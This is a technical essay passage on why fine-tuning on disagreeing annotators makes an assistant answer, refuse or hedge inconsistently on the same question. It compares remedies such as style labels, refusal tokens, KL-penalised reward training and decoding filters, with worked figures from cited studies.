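Li and colleagues use "style" to mean wording and predictability. A dataset could be uniform in both and still contain refusals for 30% of questions like the ibuprofen one, so their result supports consistent refusal policies only by analogy.

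Later work mostly tries to make the demonstrations resemble the output of the model being trained. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes several such methods. GRAPE takes responses from several models and keeps the one to which the model being trained gives the highest probability. SDFT has the model being trained rewrite the demonstrations. Neither method is designed to settle disagreements about refusals, but both could do so by accident. If GRAPE's candidates for a contested prompt included a stock refusal, it might select the refusal because the wording is predictable. With SDFT, the model could likewise rewrite the demonstrations in the style it already tends to produce.

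### Labels for the style or the annotator

A developer can also keep every demonstration and add a label that names its style. The model with the lowest loss then has a separate distribution of responses for each label. If the software always supplies the direct-answer label, the model answers directly, even though half the demonstrations did something else.

In *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (2020), Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues tested style labels on a conversational model with 2.7 billion parameters. They added one of 217 labels, such as "Curious" or "Businesslike", to the end of the conversation so far. They trained one version with labels on all its examples, one with labels on 75% of them, and one with no labels. A classifier then checked whether each new reply matched a target style, with every style requested about equally often.

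| Training examples with a label | Replies in the target style, label supplied | Replies in the target style, label omitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 0.5% |
| 75% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| All | 14.0% | 0.4% |

Guessing at random would give 0.5%. The classifier identified the intended style of only 13% of human-written replies, so the models' match rates with a label are better than they look. People who chatted with the models and chose from five possible styles were right 35% to 41% of the time when the software gave the model a label, and 14% to 18% of the time when it didn't. For the model trained with 75% labels, supplying the label slightly lowered ratings of how human its replies seemed, from 4.10 to 3.77 out of 5.

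When the software omits the label, the model has no information about which style to use. A model trained on some demonstrations without labels has learned to answer unlabelled prompts in the usual mixture of styles. If a company includes the label in its app but forgets it in its API, API users still get inconsistent styles.

A model trained only on labelled demonstrations has never trained on an unlabelled prompt, so its training loss doesn't determine how it responds to one. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, such a model's replies to unlabelled prompts had a perplexity of 4.03 under a separate language model, compared with 3.76 for the model trained with 75% labels and 3.63 for the one trained with none. Leaving some demonstrations unlabelled therefore makes these replies more normal, but they come from the mixture of styles that the developer wanted to avoid.

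Jain and colleagues put the label at the start of the response, so that the model predicts it before writing anything else. One special token marks refusals and another marks all other responses. On the ibuprofen question, a matching model would give the refusal token a probability of 0.30. If the software sampled the label, the model would still refuse 30% of the time. The software can instead use the refusal token only when its probability is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would never use the token for this question, and with a threshold of 0.2, it always would.

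The refusal token's probability covers every wording of a refusal, so this method avoids the problem greedy decoding has with direct answers that begin in many different ways. However, the developer would need a third token to separate direct answers from hedges, which would make up 71% and 29% of the responses marked as non-refusals.

Jain and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 1,379 queries, without applying a threshold. All five were of the same type for 87% of queries, compared with 81% for a model trained without the tokens. The theory predicts that sampling the token won't improve consistency. Perhaps the tokens helped the model learn more precisely which queries to refuse.

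The model's responses didn't always match the token it began them with. A judge classified 1,019 of the 1,048 responses that began with the refusal token as refusals, but only 277 of the 323 that began with the non-refusal token as answers. The other 46 (14%) were refusals, so forcing the non-refusal token would not have prevented every refusal. Many of the 29 mismatches that began with the refusal token were hedges, in which the model said it had no personal opinions and then answered the question.

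Lowering the threshold makes the model wrongly answer fewer queries but wrongly refuse more. With a threshold of 0.1, the model refused 22.8% of harmless queries that resembled ones it should refuse, up from 13.3% with ordinary sampling. Using a separate token for each category of refusal gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for two of the five categories raised their refusal rates from about 85% to 90% and 94%, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

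A label can also identify the annotator. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of four annotators, using that annotator's judgments of hundreds of sentence pairs and explanations for them. They then trained each adapter further with a method called CAPO, which teaches the model to prefer that annotator's response over another annotator's response to the same item. CAPO treats the other response as valid but less typical of the target annotator.

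A judge model matched each output to one of four annotators, so chance accuracy was 25%. For outputs from Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, the judge was right 30.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 32.8% after CAPO on one task, and 51.2% and 56.0% on the other. A single model trained on all the annotators' work with annotator identifiers separated them much less well. An annotator's habits are hard to detect in a single response, even one written by the annotator. The best classifier identified the author of one human annotation 56.5% of the time, but reached 96.4% when it averaged 50 annotations by the same person.

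For a chat assistant, this approach would mean choosing one annotator and running that person's adapter for all users. Without the adapter, the model would lose all its training on demonstrations instead of returning to the mixture of styles. The assistant would also be only as consistent as the chosen annotator. If that person refused the ibuprofen question on some days and answered it on others, the model would learn the same inconsistency. Each adapter learns from only one person's share of the data, and Chen and colleagues note that storage grows with the number of annotators and that a new annotator has too little history to train on. They tested the method on judgments about the meaning of sentences, so whether it would capture refusal habits is unknown.

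### A different objective

Cross-entropy makes full commitment infinitely costly because it averages over the annotators' responses. The reverse divergence averages over the model's responses instead:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

If the model always answers directly and predicts the wording within that style as well as before, this divergence is ln(1 / 0.50), or 0.69 nats. Styles that the model never uses add nothing to it. If the model always refused, the divergence would be 1.20 nats, and if it always hedged, 1.61 nats.

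Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with the reverse divergence would not by itself make the assistant consistent. Cross-entropy is usually described as "mode covering", meaning that the model spreads its probability over everything in the data, and the reverse divergence as "mode seeking". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training with human preferences, explains that a mode-seeking model can concentrate on one likely kind of output and leave out the others. However, the reverse divergence is still zero only when the model matches the annotators, so if the model can represent their mixture of styles, training does not push it towards a single one.

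A reward gives the model a reason to commit. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model p:

Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y and β is the penalty weight. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best model is

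q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof consists of rewriting the objective as β log Z − β KL(q‖q*), which is largest when q = q*.

Suppose that direct answers get a reward 0.2 higher than refusals and hedges, and that β is 0.1. The probability of answering directly is multiplied by e², or 7.39, before renormalising:

0.50 × 7.39 / (0.50 × 7.39 + 0.30 + 0.20) ≈ 0.88

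The share of direct answers rises from 50% to 88%, while refusals fall from 30% to 7% and hedges from 20% to 5%. The probability of every direct answer is multiplied by the same factor, so the model becomes more consistent in style but still words its direct answers with as much variety as before.

Reward models usually express preferences as log-odds, so an advantage of 0.2 means raters prefer a direct answer to a refusal in only 55% of comparisons. The table applies the formula to other preferences, with β fixed at 0.1.

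| Reward advantage | Comparisons won by the favoured style | Answer / refuse / hedge | Chance that two tries differ in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 / 30 / 20 | 62% |
| 0.1 for answering | 52% | 73 / 16 / 11 | 43% |
| 0.2 for answering | 55% | 88 / 7 / 5 | 22% |
| 0.5 for answering | 62% | 99.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 1.3% |
| 0.2 for refusing | 55% | 17 / 76 / 7 | 39% |

Training turns a slight majority among raters into a strong tendency in the model. If a few raters changed their minds, a 55% majority for answering could become a 55% majority for refusing, and the assistant would go from usually answering to usually refusing.

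A style whose rewards vary between responses can become dominant without having a higher average reward, because its share is multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over its responses. Suppose every refusal and hedge gets a reward of zero, while half of the direct answers get 0.2 and half get −0.2. All three styles have an average reward of zero, but the share of direct answers rises to 79% because the gain from the good ones is much larger than the loss from the bad ones.

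Researchers disagree about how well the penalty limits commitment. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that a penalised model keeps every option's probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs. This is a weak guarantee for users, since even the 0.4% refusal rate in the table satisfies it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts only with careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. With rewards of 1 for direct answers and 0.8 for each of the other two styles, the shares would be 38%, 31% and 31%, which is even more mixed than the demonstrations.

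According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the choice between forward and reverse divergence matters less than most people assume, because the reward, the starting model and the strength of the penalty also determine which distribution training aims for. This is consistent with the formula, in which the shares would stay at 50%, 30% and 20% for any value of β if raters were indifferent between the three styles. Real training may still favour one style more strongly than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that if a model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, a small β leads training towards whichever available model earns more reward, even one that produces only a few different outputs.

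With no penalty, the best model would produce only the response with the highest reward, word for word. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward. The assistant would be completely consistent but would lose all variety in wording.

A developer can also write rules for the reward instead of learning it from raters. Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's policy down into simple statements about a response, such as whether it contains an apology or criticises the user. A language model judged whether each statement was true, and a weighted sum of its judgments became part of the reward. They needed only 518 human-labelled responses to tune the judge's instructions. The resulting model scored 97.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings. The method depends on a capable judge, since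 accuracy on the individual statements ranged from 44% for the smallest judge model to 94% for the largest. The combined safety and usefulness score doesn't measure whether the model gives the same type of response each time it receives the same prompt.

### Decoding rules

Changing the decoding settings takes the least work because it needs no training, but the settings apply to tokens rather than to the styles the developer cares about. In the running example, greedy decoding always produces a refusal, and the rule proposed in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* would preserve that refusal even if it were a mistake.

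A developer who knows which style is right can enforce it by filtering. The software samples a response, checks its style with a classifier, and tries again if the style is wrong. Korbak and colleagues call this the simplest decoding method for imposing a preference on a model. On the ibuprofen question, a direct answer would take two tries on average and a hedge would take five. If the model refused a question 99% of the time, any other style would take at least a hundred tries on average. Users would also see any response the classifier wrongly accepted.

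The software could instead write the first word of the response itself. After "Yes", a matching model always continues with a direct answer to the ibuprofen question. But the developer would have to know in advance that "Yes" suits the question. If a user asked about taking ibuprofen with a stomach ulcer, starting the response with "Yes" could be dangerous.

If nobody has decided which style is right, the software could sample several responses and return one from the most common style. When opinion is divided, this needs many samples to produce a consistent style. With five samples, and ties broken at random, the user would get a direct answer 61% of the time, a refusal 26% and a hedge 13%. Two users would still get different styles 54% of the time, and each response would use five times the computation. Getting a direct answer 99% of the time would take about a hundred samples. It would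 use less computation to find the most common style once for each kind of question and rewrite the demonstrations to match.

### The case against commitment

Disagreement among annotators is informative. A question that 30% of them refuse is probably closer to the boundary than one that only 1% refuse, and a model that matches the annotators' proportions preserves this difference. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that a language model's full distribution lets developers measure uncertainty and deploy the model more safely where mistakes have serious consequences. A model that reinforcement learning has moved to 88% direct answers no longer shows how divided the annotators were.

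A service can keep that information without giving users random responses. It can use the probability of a refusal to decide when to add a warning or send a conversation to a human reviewer, and still treat identical questions the same way. In the method used by Jain and colleagues, the model estimates how likely a refusal is, and a fixed threshold determines what it does. The estimate has to be reasonably accurate. In their experiments, the predicted probability of the refusal token was off by 12 percentage points on average.

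A committed model can also consistently use the wrong style. Suppose 1,000 people ask the ibuprofen question, and nobody knows which style is best for them. The table shows how many would get the wrong style from a model that always answers directly and from the matching model.

| Best style | Always answers directly | Matching model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 0 | 500 |
| Refusing | 1,000 | 700 |
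| Hedging | 1,000 | 800 |

The matching model limits the damage in the worst case. But if the annotators' shares are also the chances that each style is best, the committed model does better on average, with 500 wrong responses against 620. A consistent error is also easier to find, because a tester will see it on the first try, and the developer can then correct it for everyone. Until someone notices it, though, users who ask again will get the same error. This matters more if many companies use the same model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that unfairness increases when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm.

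Matching is the right goal for what Sorensen and colleagues call a distributionally pluralistic model, which is as likely to give each response as a chosen population is. Such a model is useful for simulating groups of people or trying out a survey before paying for respondents. They recommend training it on more data from the population. A developer who wanted to predict what annotators would do with the ibuprofen question should keep the 30% refusal rate.

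The range of views in a population doesn't justify a chat assistant giving one user a view drawn at random. If 30% of pharmacists would decline to advise a stranger about wine and ibuprofen, no pharmacist would conclude that they should decline 30% of the time. Each would settle on a practice and be able to give reasons for it. Nor does it help a customer who is refused that the next customer will get an answer.

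Sorensen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour "needs to be tightly controlled", and that a model matched to a population also reproduces its harmful views in proportion to how common they are. They also ask which population a general assistant should match. The annotators are a poor candidate. For example, OpenAI did not choose InstructGPT's contractors to represent its users.

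A model could match the right population perfectly and still fail individual users. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses these figures gives A to 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Half of its responses are A overall, as in the population, but it is badly wrong about both groups. In the same way, an assistant could match the population's overall refusal rate while mostly refusing the people who want answers.

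A model can also respect different views while responding consistently. Sorensen and colleagues describe two other kinds of pluralism that allow this. A steerable model adopts a perspective that the user or developer specifies, much as a model trained with style labels adopts the style it is given. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers in one response. Sorensen and colleagues argue for the Overton kind partly because current models often give confident advice that changes from one time to the next. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their outputs.

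This works better for opinions than for refusals. A response can explain both sides of a dispute about drug policy, but it can't both give and withhold the information about ibuprofen. It can say that professionals differ on whether to answer such questions online and then answer with a warning, but the 30% of annotators who refused would presumably still object.

### Why the loss cannot choose the style

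Among models that commit equally strongly to one style, the one that answers directly has the lowest cross-entropy loss on the ibuprofen question. This doesn't show that direct answers are the right choice, because the loss is lowest only because most of the demonstrations are direct answers, and that depends on whom the developer hired. If the developer bought twice as many demonstrations from the annotators who refuse, the shares would become 38% direct answers, 46% refusals and 15% hedges. A model that refuses would then have the lowest loss, although nothing about wine or ibuprofen had changed. The loss would also be the same whether those annotators refused because many people who ask have stomach ulcers or because they refuse anything that mentions a drug.

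Learning a reward from raters doesn't solve this problem, because the rewards depend on which raters the developer asked. Korbak and colleagues separate what a model should do from how to train it to do so, and the methods in this section address only the second. Mu and colleagues likewise assume that the people responsible have agreed on a policy before training starts. To set a policy for the ibuprofen question, those people would need to know how many users who ask it have ulcers or take blood thinners, how many would heed a warning, and what users do after a refusal. The share of each style in the demonstrations doesn't provide this information.
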